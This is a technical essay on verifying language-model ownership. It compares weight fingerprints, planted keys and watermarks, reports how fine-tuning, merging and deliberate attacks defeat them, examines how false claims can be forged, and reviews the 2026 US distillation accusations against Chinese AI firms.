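REEF gives high scores to most descendants, but also to unrelated models. The pruned descendant scored lower than the average unrelated model. Part of the problem is the usual formula for CKA, REEF's similarity measure. With 200 prompts and 8,192 dimensions, it gives two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976. A corrected formula lowers this to 0.001, but unrelated trained models still average 0.69. The same architectures with random weights average 0.46, so training makes models' activations more alike.

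The comparison uses a threshold of 0.5 for every method, which is unfair to several. HuRef's average score for unrelated models is only 0.003, so a lower threshold would probably detect Chinese-LLaMA-2. AttnDiff might do well with a higher threshold. At 0.5, TrFP classified all 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs correctly, but the pairs came from only seven families, as in LeaFBench.

**Quantization** is usually the mildest change, because it rounds each weight slightly and leaves it in place. Both weight comparisons in LeaFBench ranked the quantized copies perfectly. One exception came in the TrFP tests, where HuRef gave a quantized OLMo 2 a similarity of only 0.007 to its original. The other methods scored that copy above 0.85, so the cause may be how the software read the compressed weights.

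**Adapters** also leave most of the model unchanged. The most common kind, LoRA, freezes a weight matrix and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a typical rank of 32, training adjusts 262,144 numbers and leaves the original 16.8 million unchanged. If the developer distributes the adapter as a separate file, even the hash of the original weights still matches.

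Training an adapter can erase planted keys. In *KinGuard* (2026), two passes over ordinary instruction data removed all the keys of a scheme called Chain&Hash. *DNF* (2026) reports the same result for what appears to be the same scheme. The two papers disagree about Instructional Fingerprinting, which kept all its keys after fine-tuning in *DNF* but was unreliable in *KinGuard*. An owner therefore can't assume that a published survival rate applies to another model or training set.

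**Fine-tuning** on a small dataset barely affects the weight comparisons, but researchers often don't test heavier training. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) reports a typical set of tests: 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, pruning of 20% and 50% of the weights, and short training runs on four sets of instructions or conversations. One of these runs used 38,400 examples. Passing such tests is weak evidence that an identifier would survive training on hundreds of billions of tokens.

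Long continued training lowers the HuRef score more than it lowers the plain cosine, probably because HuRef multiplies several matrices and the changes compound. If four matrices each keep a cosine of 0.53 with their originals and their changes are unrelated, the cosine of the product is about 0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08. Code Llama's measured score was even lower. But its hidden units had kept their positions, so Zhu and colleagues' matching test still detected its descent from Llama 2.

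HuRef could not distinguish Qwen2.5-Coder from an unrelated model in the *AWM* tests, but in LeaFBench it ranked the instruction-tuned version above almost every unrelated model. The results may differ because a correct ranking requires only a tiny margin, or because Shao and colleagues had adapted HuRef to newer kinds of attention.

**Pruning** that sets small weights to zero leaves the rest in place, so most comparisons still work. Removing whole units or layers changes the shape of the matrices, and a plain cosine then compares weights that don't correspond. The 2.7-billion-parameter model in the table scored no higher than an unrelated one. HuRef's score for it was 0.57 just after pruning and 0.41 after the further pretraining that restored its abilities. Methods that first match up the layers or units, such as AWM, work much better.

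**Merging** is mild for fingerprints and severe for planted keys. Developers usually merge models with a common ancestor. Let B be the ancestor's weights, and let the two parents be B + δ and B + ε. Their average is

B + δ/2 + ε/2

The merge fully preserves the shared base weights B, which are most of what a weight comparison measures, but it halves the fine-tuning change δ, which contains any planted key. All three parents in the merging test descend from Mistral-7B, so their high scores show that the merged model belongs to the Mistral family but don't measure how much each parent contributed. In *DNF*, most of the Chain&Hash keys were gone once the marked model's share fell to about half. Instructional Fingerprinting keys lasted much longer in *DNF* but disappeared quickly in *KinGuard*.

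### The argument that a copier can always win

All these changes were made for ordinary reasons. Someone who wants to hide a copy can run the owner's test on it, change the weights, and repeat until the test fails. This suggests a general argument against every identifier:

1. The copier knows how the test works.
2. The copier knows or can infer any secret that the test uses.
3. Making the test fail costs less than the model is worth.
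4. So a copier who holds the weights can always defeat the test at a profit.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is true only in some cases.

Copiers know most tests, because researchers publish them. Keeping a test secret would help the owner at first, but nobody else could check its false-match rate, so a court would have little reason to trust it. But a copier who releases a model knows only the tests that exist at the time. Other people download the weights, and the copier can't change those downloads when someone publishes a better test. For example, AWM easily recognised the version of Qwen2.5-Coder that HuRef had missed. A copier who offers the model only as an online service is in a stronger position, because they can keep changing it.

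Some tests are public but use secret inputs. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* simulates a copier who knows exactly how TrFP works but not which 200 prompts the owner uses. The copier trained the model to lower its similarity score on 200 other prompts. The score on those prompts fell towards −1, the lowest possible value, but the score on the owner's prompts stayed above the threshold of 0.5 throughout. A stronger attack damaged the model's performance and had little further effect on that score. This result is encouraging but covers two models, 1,000 training steps and one kind of attack. An owner should also use new prompts after any test that reveals the old ones.

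In *iSeal*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to planted keys by keeping part of the secret outside the model. A registration authority picks a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits, and software uses it to build an encoder that scrambles text. The owner trains the model to unscramble the text and write it in an error-correcting code. In a dispute, a judge uses the encoder to query the suspect model and accepts answers that are close enough to the expected ones.

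A copier who sees a few of these exchanges should learn nothing useful about the others. Xiong and colleagues detected all 12 marked models under more than ten kinds of attack, some of which reduced earlier schemes' detection rate to 0%. The protection depends on the authority and the judge keeping the encoder secret. The scrambled queries also look unlike ordinary text, so a copier could notice them without knowing what they mean.

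The effort needed to remove an identifier varies greatly. Reordering hidden units takes almost no compute and defeats a plain cosine similarity between weights. Code Llama's descent from Llama 2 was still detectable after further training equal to a quarter of what Meta had given Llama 2. But its developers weren't trying to hide its ancestry, so this doesn't show that deliberate removal would take as much training.

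Owners can make an identifier harder to remove by basing it on features that the model needs to work. If no function-preserving change affects the identifier, a copier has to alter what the model computes to remove it, and risks making the model worse. Christ et al. and Zeng et al. both saw the model get worse in their removal experiments, but neither experiment rules out an untried attack that does less damage.

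Identifiers based on outputs are easier to defeat because the copier's own software delivers the answers and can alter them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) defeated verification for most of the ten black-box schemes they examined while keeping the models useful. A failed match under such a scheme is therefore only weak evidence that the suspect model is not a copy.

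### Using several identifiers

An owner can also use several identifiers, so that a copier has to remove all of them. If a copier has a 60% chance of removing any one identifier, and the owner uses three independent ones, the chance of removing all three is 0.6³, or about 22%.

More tests also create more chances of a false match. If each of three tests has a false-match rate of 1% and the owner accepts a single match, the combined rate is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Requiring two matches lowers it to about 0.03%, but the copier then has about a 65% chance of escaping by removing at least two of the three identifiers. It is often better to accept one match but set a stricter threshold for each test.

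These calculations depend on the identifiers failing for different reasons. HuRef and GhostSpec both use products of the query and key matrices, so a change that damages one will often damage the other. A weight comparison and a set of planted keys have less in common. A verifier with only black-box access has fewer options, but Shao and colleagues point to some that don't depend on the text, such as the delays between tokens. Rewording answers doesn't hide these delays, though moving the model to different hardware might change them.

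A copied model is also harder to identify when a service combines it with other models. If the copy writes only some of the answers, the other models' answers dilute its signal. Even a positive match does not show which component came from the owner's model or how much that component contributed.

### When no weights are copied

Weight comparisons cannot link a distilled student to its teacher if the student starts from new random weights. They scored perfectly on LeaFBench's distilled models because those students began as copies of the source model. Output-based methods got AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.57 on the same students, so learning from another teacher had left little recognisable behaviour from the source. Shao and colleagues did not test whether any method could identify the teacher.

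Similar outputs are a reason to suspect distillation, but they can have other explanations. Two developers may have used similar data, or the student's developer may have used text that someone else had collected from the teacher. For example, an OpenAI model generated the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset, so anyone who trains on Alpaca trains on OpenAI outputs, even without an OpenAI account. A model that calls itself ChatGPT may have picked up the name in the same way. Different outputs don't rule out distillation either, since some students write very differently from their teachers.

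A secret watermark in the teacher's answers would be better evidence. Earlier experiments showed that a student model can learn a text watermark from its teacher, and an unrelated model would match it only by chance. A match would show that watermarked text got into the student's training data, though not who collected it. If the provider used a different secret watermark for each customer, the match could also point to an account. But further training on ordinary text can remove the watermark, so a student without it may still have been trained on the teacher's answers.

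Account records can show that someone requested millions of answers, and perhaps who it was, but not what they did with them. Proving distillation therefore also requires evidence that the answers were used to train another model.

### The accusations of September 2026

In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), says, for instance, that Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

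The published evidence is about accounts and traffic. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, use of resellers, and up to millions of queries on a single topic. It doesn't mention any fingerprint of the resulting models. The agencies may have other intelligence about how the companies used the data, but they haven't published it.

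The advisory's list of distilled models is also hard to reconcile with its dates. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled these models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Those two can't have contributed to the original R1 and V3, which DeepSeek had released by January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the stated period is wrong.

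Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* had made similar accusations using similar evidence. It attributes three campaigns to particular laboratories by matching IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It reports more than 150,000 exchanges for DeepSeek. If each averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 million tokens, slightly less than the fine-tuning data for Vicuna 1.5. This is far less than pretraining data but enough to change how a model answers.

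Critics had already raised the missing link between collection and use. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that researchers saw no evidence that Moonshot had distilled Kimi K3. After the advisory, China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and distillation a common, neutral technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). None of the six companies named in the advisory answered requests for comment (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

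The agencies also advise American companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. The stated purpose is to make the answers less useful as training data, but a provider could also choose the alterations with a secret key and later look for them in a suspect's model. That would provide evidence that the answers were used for training, which account records do not. However, any honest customer whom the provider wrongly suspects would also receive altered answers.

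## False claims and forged identifiers

A company might falsely claim that a competitor copied its model, or someone might download a popular model, add a watermark and pose as its developer. A fingerprint can't expose such an impostor because, as Xiong and colleagues point out, anyone with access to a model can extract the same features that its developer can.

The simplest way to make a false claim against an unrelated model is to choose the questions after seeing its answers. Suppose two unrelated models agree on 10% of unusual questions. An accuser who asks both models 1,000 such questions will find about 100 matching answers and can show 20 of them to a court. If the accuser had chosen those 20 questions beforehand, the chance of 20 matches would have been 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. But the accuser chose them because the answers matched, so the 20 matches are not evidence that the models are related.

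Registering the questions in advance rules out this trick, but an accuser can still register questions to which many unrelated models respond alike.

### False claims registered in advance

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, tested false ownership claims on image classifiers. The accuser publishes a dated commitment to a model, a set of images and the label expected for each. A judge later runs the images through the suspect model. The claim succeeds if enough labels match and the accuser's commitment predates any made by the suspect model's developer. In most schemes, the expected labels are wrong, because any good classifier would give the right ones.

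False claims are possible because classifiers make some of the same mistakes. An adversarial example, which is an image altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, often fools other models trained separately on similar data. A dishonest accuser can register such images before the suspect model exists.

How easily a false claim succeeds depends on the judge's threshold. Liu and colleagues tried a low threshold set from independent models, a high one set from real copies, and the average of the two. They attacked six schemes with 100 images each. Every false claim succeeded at the average threshold, and most succeeded at the high one. One target, Amazon's image-analysis service Rekognition, gave 68% of the expected labels, above the highest threshold for any of the five schemes that count labels, which was 59%. The accuser's model can be less accurate than the one claimed. In one test,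 a model with 75% accuracy was enough to claim one with 86%.

A judge can defend against false claims by running the accuser's images through independently trained models and rejecting the claim if those match too. This works only if the accuser registered the images before the suspect model appeared. Otherwise the accuser can tailor them to the suspect model alone, and the judge's models won't match. Developers can also train their models to resist adversarial examples. In one test this cut the share of matching labels from 94.3% to 32.5%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The remaining 32.5% would still have exceeded one scheme's average threshold of 29%.

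### Choosing the inputs of a white-box comparison

Some white-box methods also let the accuser choose the inputs. HuRef multiplies weight matrices by the embeddings of chosen tokens. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, searched for tokens that would make two unrelated models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, look alike. They raised the similarity of the models' HuRef feature vectors from 28% to 95% without changing either model. A judge can prevent this by requiring the accuser to follow HuRef's own rule, which is to use the rarest tokens in a fixed reference text.

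Making a false claim with REEF doesn't require a search. REEF gave Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B a similarity of 0.20 on the TruthfulQA questions and 0.68 on sentences from film reviews, so an accuser could report only the second result.

SELF needs no inputs because it compares singular values and eigenvalues computed from the query and key matrices. It was correct 99.6% of the time on LeaFBench, with a threshold chosen on the same benchmark. But an accuser could choose which layers to compare. In the researchers' other tests, comparing the first eight layers separated all related models from unrelated ones, while comparing the last eight did not. So even when a method uses no inputs, the rest of it needs to be fixed in advance.

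### Matches caused by changing or training a model

A provider may want a false match to sell a cheap model as an expensive one. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) showed that fine-tuning can make a model pass as another in four black-box tests. The ellipse signature is hard but not impossible to forge. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) instead proposes using the order in which a model ranks its tokens as the signature. Any change to the weights completely changes that signature, so it can't identify descendants.

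An honest developer's model can also match if it was trained on text from a watermarked model. The watermark in *The Shape of Ownership* is a particular way of structuring answers on one subject. A student model distilled from the watermarked teacher passed the ownership test when only 5% of its training data concerned that subject. Such a match is good evidence that the student was trained on the teacher's text, but not that anyone copied the teacher's weights.

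### Making the outputs spell a chosen pattern

In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attribute false claims to tests that check only whether two models respond alike. An accuser can pass such a test with very easy images, which every competent classifier labels with high confidence. FIT-Print instead requires the outputs to form a pattern that the owner registers beforehand. In the main tests, the pattern was a 256-bit picture, 16 by 16, of a file and a pen.

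The method leaves the model unchanged. An optimisation program alters 256 images until the model's responses give the required pattern of bits. In one version, the verifier runs each altered image and its original through the model. The bit is 1 if the two outputs have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92, and −1 otherwise. The program also uses fine-tuned and pruned copies of the model, so that the images will work on models derived from it. The owner registers the model, the images and the pattern with a date.

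A suspect matches if at most 80 of the 256 bits are wrong. Random bits would meet this threshold less than once in a billion tries. All 48 reused models matched. None of the 144 comparisons with independent models produced a match, whereas five older black-box methods gave false matches in 4% to 40% of these comparisons. With only 144 comparisons, the actual rate of false matches could still be about 2%.

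The one-in-a-billion figure assumes that an unrelated model's bits are like coin flips, so it would get 50% of them wrong on average. When the verifier could see only the top label, independent models got an average of 37% wrong in one version of the method and 40% in the other. These averages are closer to the 31.6% limit for a match, so the real false-match rate must be higher than one in a billion.

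Requiring a particular response doesn't stop false claims by itself, because two of the schemes that Liu and colleagues defeated also required one. A long pattern should be harder to transfer to other models than a single wrong label. FIT-Print reports failed attempts to make its images also work on independent models, but acknowledges that it has no proof. The scheme must also limit which patterns an accuser can choose, or the accuser could register one that many models already produce. It also needs a trusted registry, which doesn't exist yet.

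Language-model schemes have similar safeguards. *MergePrint* (2024) optimises the queries for its planted keys but penalises any query that gets the planted response from the unmarked base model. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) uses private multiple-choice questions and counts how often the suspect picks the target option. Its average AUC over four model families was 0.986, compared with 0.793 for TRAP. The AUC measures how well the method separates descendants from independent models when the owner is honest, not whether a dishonest owner could cheat.

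### Chain & Hash

A more direct safeguard is to take the choice of answers away from the owner. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, do this for planted keys:

1. Write k questions, for example ten. They can be random strings of tokens or natural but unusual questions.
2. Write a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" or "Without a doubt".
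3. For each question, join that question, the full set of questions and the full list of answers into one text, and hash it with SHA-256.
4. Read the last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255. The answer with that number on the list goes with the question.
5. Fine-tune the model to give these answers.

Anyone who has the questions and the list can recompute the pairs. Changing one question changes every hash, so the owner can't adjust one pair without reshuffling the others.

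If an unrelated model gives each assigned answer with probability 1/256, the chance that it gets all k right is (1/256)ᵏ. For two questions that is 1 in 65,536, and for ten it is about 10⁻²⁴. But fine-tuning destroys some keys, so Russinovich and colleagues accept a match if only two of ten answers are right. This makes a lucky match far more likely:

| Right answers required, out of 10 | Chance if each has probability 1/256 | Chance if each has probability 1/1,000 |
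|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 10⁻³⁰ |

Russinovich and colleagues assume that an unmarked model has a 1/1,000 chance of giving an assigned answer, because unmarked models gave those answers less often than that. The false-match rate is then about 1 in 22,000. This is low for a single suspect, but a library of 2 million models would produce about 90 false matches.

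These figures are for one set of questions. A dishonest claimant who already knows how a model answers could keep changing the set until the hashes happen to assign enough of those answers. If every answer is on the list, matching all ten takes about 10²⁴ tries, but matching two takes only about 1,500, which a computer can do almost instantly. Forgery is computationally infeasible, as Russinovich and colleagues claim, only when the judge requires most of the answers to match. A judge who accepts two matches must require the claimant to have registered the questions before the suspect model appeared.

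### How Chain & Hash holds up

In models without special training, a system prompt to talk like a pirate or discuss only the weather could completely suppress the planted answers. Russinovich and colleagues therefore trained the models with many different system prompts. Under seven test prompts, the probability of the right answer stayed above 99% for random questions and averaged 83% for natural ones. Storing the weights in 8 bits lowered the probability by less than 2.5 percentage points. When another model paraphrased every reply, only two of ten answers remained recognisable, the minimum needed to pass.

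After fine-tuning, they counted how many trials a verifier needs for a 99% chance of getting two different right answers. Since one trial was sometimes enough, a trial must be a round of several questions. The table gives the range with no system prompt and with each of the seven:

| Model and fine-tuning | Random questions | Natural questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, general instructions | 1 to 2 | 1 to 270 |
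| Llama-3-8B, instructions and then medical conversations | 2 to 6 | 3 to 35 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, medical conversations | 1 to 25 | 1 to 2 |

The keys survived in every case, although in the *KinGuard* tests short fine-tuning erased all of them. Random questions did better in the first two rows and worse in the third.

Repeated rounds also give an unrelated model more chances to match. If such a model gives each assigned answer with probability 1/1,000 and the verifier counts any success in any round, the false-match rate rises from 1 in 22,000 for one round to about 2.4% for 25 rounds and 72% for 270. A verifier who needs many rounds has to raise the threshold.

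### NeuralMark

The watermark that Uchida and colleagues put into a network's weights has a similar problem, because anyone can construct a secret matrix that extracts a chosen message from existing weights. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2026) describes NeuralMark, a scheme that prevents this by making the matrix determine both the message and the weights that carry it.

The owner draws a random key matrix K and hashes it to get a 256-bit message b. The owner then repeats b along the list of weights, keeps the weights that line up with a 1, and filters the remaining list again, four times by default. For example, with 16 weights and two rounds, an owner whose message is 1010 first keeps the weights at positions 1, 3, 5 and so on, and then only 1, 5, 9 and 13. A second owner, whose message is 0110, ends up with positions 3, 6, 11 and 14. The two owners' marks therefore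 sit in different weights, which makes it hard for one owner to overwrite the other's mark.

The owner averages the filtered weights in groups to get a shorter list w̃, and trains the network until the signs of w̃K match b. A verifier checks that the message is the hash of K and that at least 227 of the 256 bits are correct.

To forge a mark, someone would need to find a key that produces its own hash when multiplied by the weights that hash selects. Even a small change to the key completely changes the hash and the selected weights, so a forger can't work toward a solution step by step. Each guess succeeds with a probability below 2⁻¹²⁸, so a forger would need more than 10³⁸ guesses on average, far too many for any real computer.

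Deriving the filter from the hash is essential because claimants could otherwise select weights whose signs spell any message. Deng's method has this weakness, because anyone who holds a network can compile a list of positions that spells their own name.

In tests on an image classifier, forged keys for Uchida and colleagues' scheme reproduced a false message perfectly, while forged marks matched only about 49% of NeuralMark's bits. The comparison is uneven because Yao and colleagues optimised the forged keys for the older scheme but tried only ten random forgeries against NeuralMark. The argument from the hash is stronger evidence that NeuralMark resists forgery. NeuralMark also kept all its bits when an attacker added a second mark with 1,000 times the usual weight in training, while the same attack left the older scheme with 54% of its bits, close to chance.

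Yao and colleagues tested no language models other than two sizes of GPT-2. They also don't consider a copier who reorders the hidden units. NeuralMark reads weights by position, so the owner would have to undo the reordering first.

### Two valid marks in one model

Even a mark that nobody can forge doesn't prove who made a model, because someone who copies the model can add a genuine mark of their own. Suppose Alice trains and marks a model, and Bob steals it and adds his mark. Both marks then pass verification, and neither shows which came first. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019) describes this ambiguity.

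The usual answer is to ask each side for a working copy without the other's mark. Alice has one, but every copy Bob has contains her mark. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) argues that if Bob could remove Alice's mark, he would have done so before using the model, and there would be no dispute. But Bob may not learn how to remove the mark until Alice reveals her keys during the dispute.

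*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) requires the owner to provide both the unmarked original and a copy with a single mark. That would be unfair to an owner who embedded the mark during training, as in NeuralMark, and so never had an unmarked version.

A dated commitment shows only that someone had a model by a certain day. Suppose Carol trains a model and releases it without marking or registering it. Bob downloads it and does both. He now has the earlier registration and a copy with only his mark, so he wins on both tests. Russinovich and colleagues look instead for the claimant's mark in the earliest public version. Carol's upload doesn't contain Bob's mark, so his claim fails as long as someone can prove when she uploaded it.

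A model can also carry two legitimate marks. If Bob fine-tuned Carol's marked model with her permission and added his own mark, hers identifies the original and his identifies the new version.

Evidence of who trained a model has to come from the training. A developer can usually produce logs, data and versions of the model saved during training, while someone who copied the model starts with only the finished weights. Knowing the random seed also helps support a claim, but Unemployment Labs recovered seeds from published weights alone, so knowing an obvious seed such as 42 is weak evidence.

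### What a fair test needs

The accuser should register the model, the questions, the expected answers and the scoring rule before the suspect model appears. Liu and colleagues note that fingerprints allow an arrangement that takes less work, in which the owner registers only the model and the judge generates the questions if a dispute arises. This keeps the owner from choosing questions that favor their claim, and most owners never need any questions generated.

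The examiner should run the same test on unrelated models. If the suspect is also unrelated, its chance of scoring higher than all m comparable control models is 1/(m + 1). A false-match rate of 5% requires 19 controls, and a rate of 1% requires 99. It is hard to find that many unrelated language models. LeaFBench, the benchmark by Shao and colleagues, has only seven families, so a suspect could be compared with at most six unrelated ones, for a false-match rate of 1 in 7. The controls also have to resemble the suspect in size, language and training data, or they will look less similar to the accuser's model for reasons other than copying.

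Low false-match rates therefore have to come from a random secret, such as the key in NeuralMark, or from a symmetry like the one behind the shuffle test. The controls still help check the assumptions. If unrelated models matched 60% of NeuralMark's bits instead of 50%, the calculated rate would be wrong.

The accuser should state the rate for the whole procedure, including repeated rounds and tests that failed. The accusers in the Pangu dispute did not calculate this rate.

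A neutral examiner should run the test and choose as much of it as possible. In iSeal, for example, the registration authority chooses the test texts as well as the key. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the probability of two owners getting the same key is 16⁻³². That effectively rules out a shared key, but the court also needs to know how often an unrelated model would produce answers similar enough to pass, which has to be measured on control models.

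The examiner could also include a known descendant of the accuser's model in the test, without telling whoever scores the answers which model is which. If the known descendant doesn't match the accuser's model, a negative result for the suspect is weak evidence that the suspect is unrelated.
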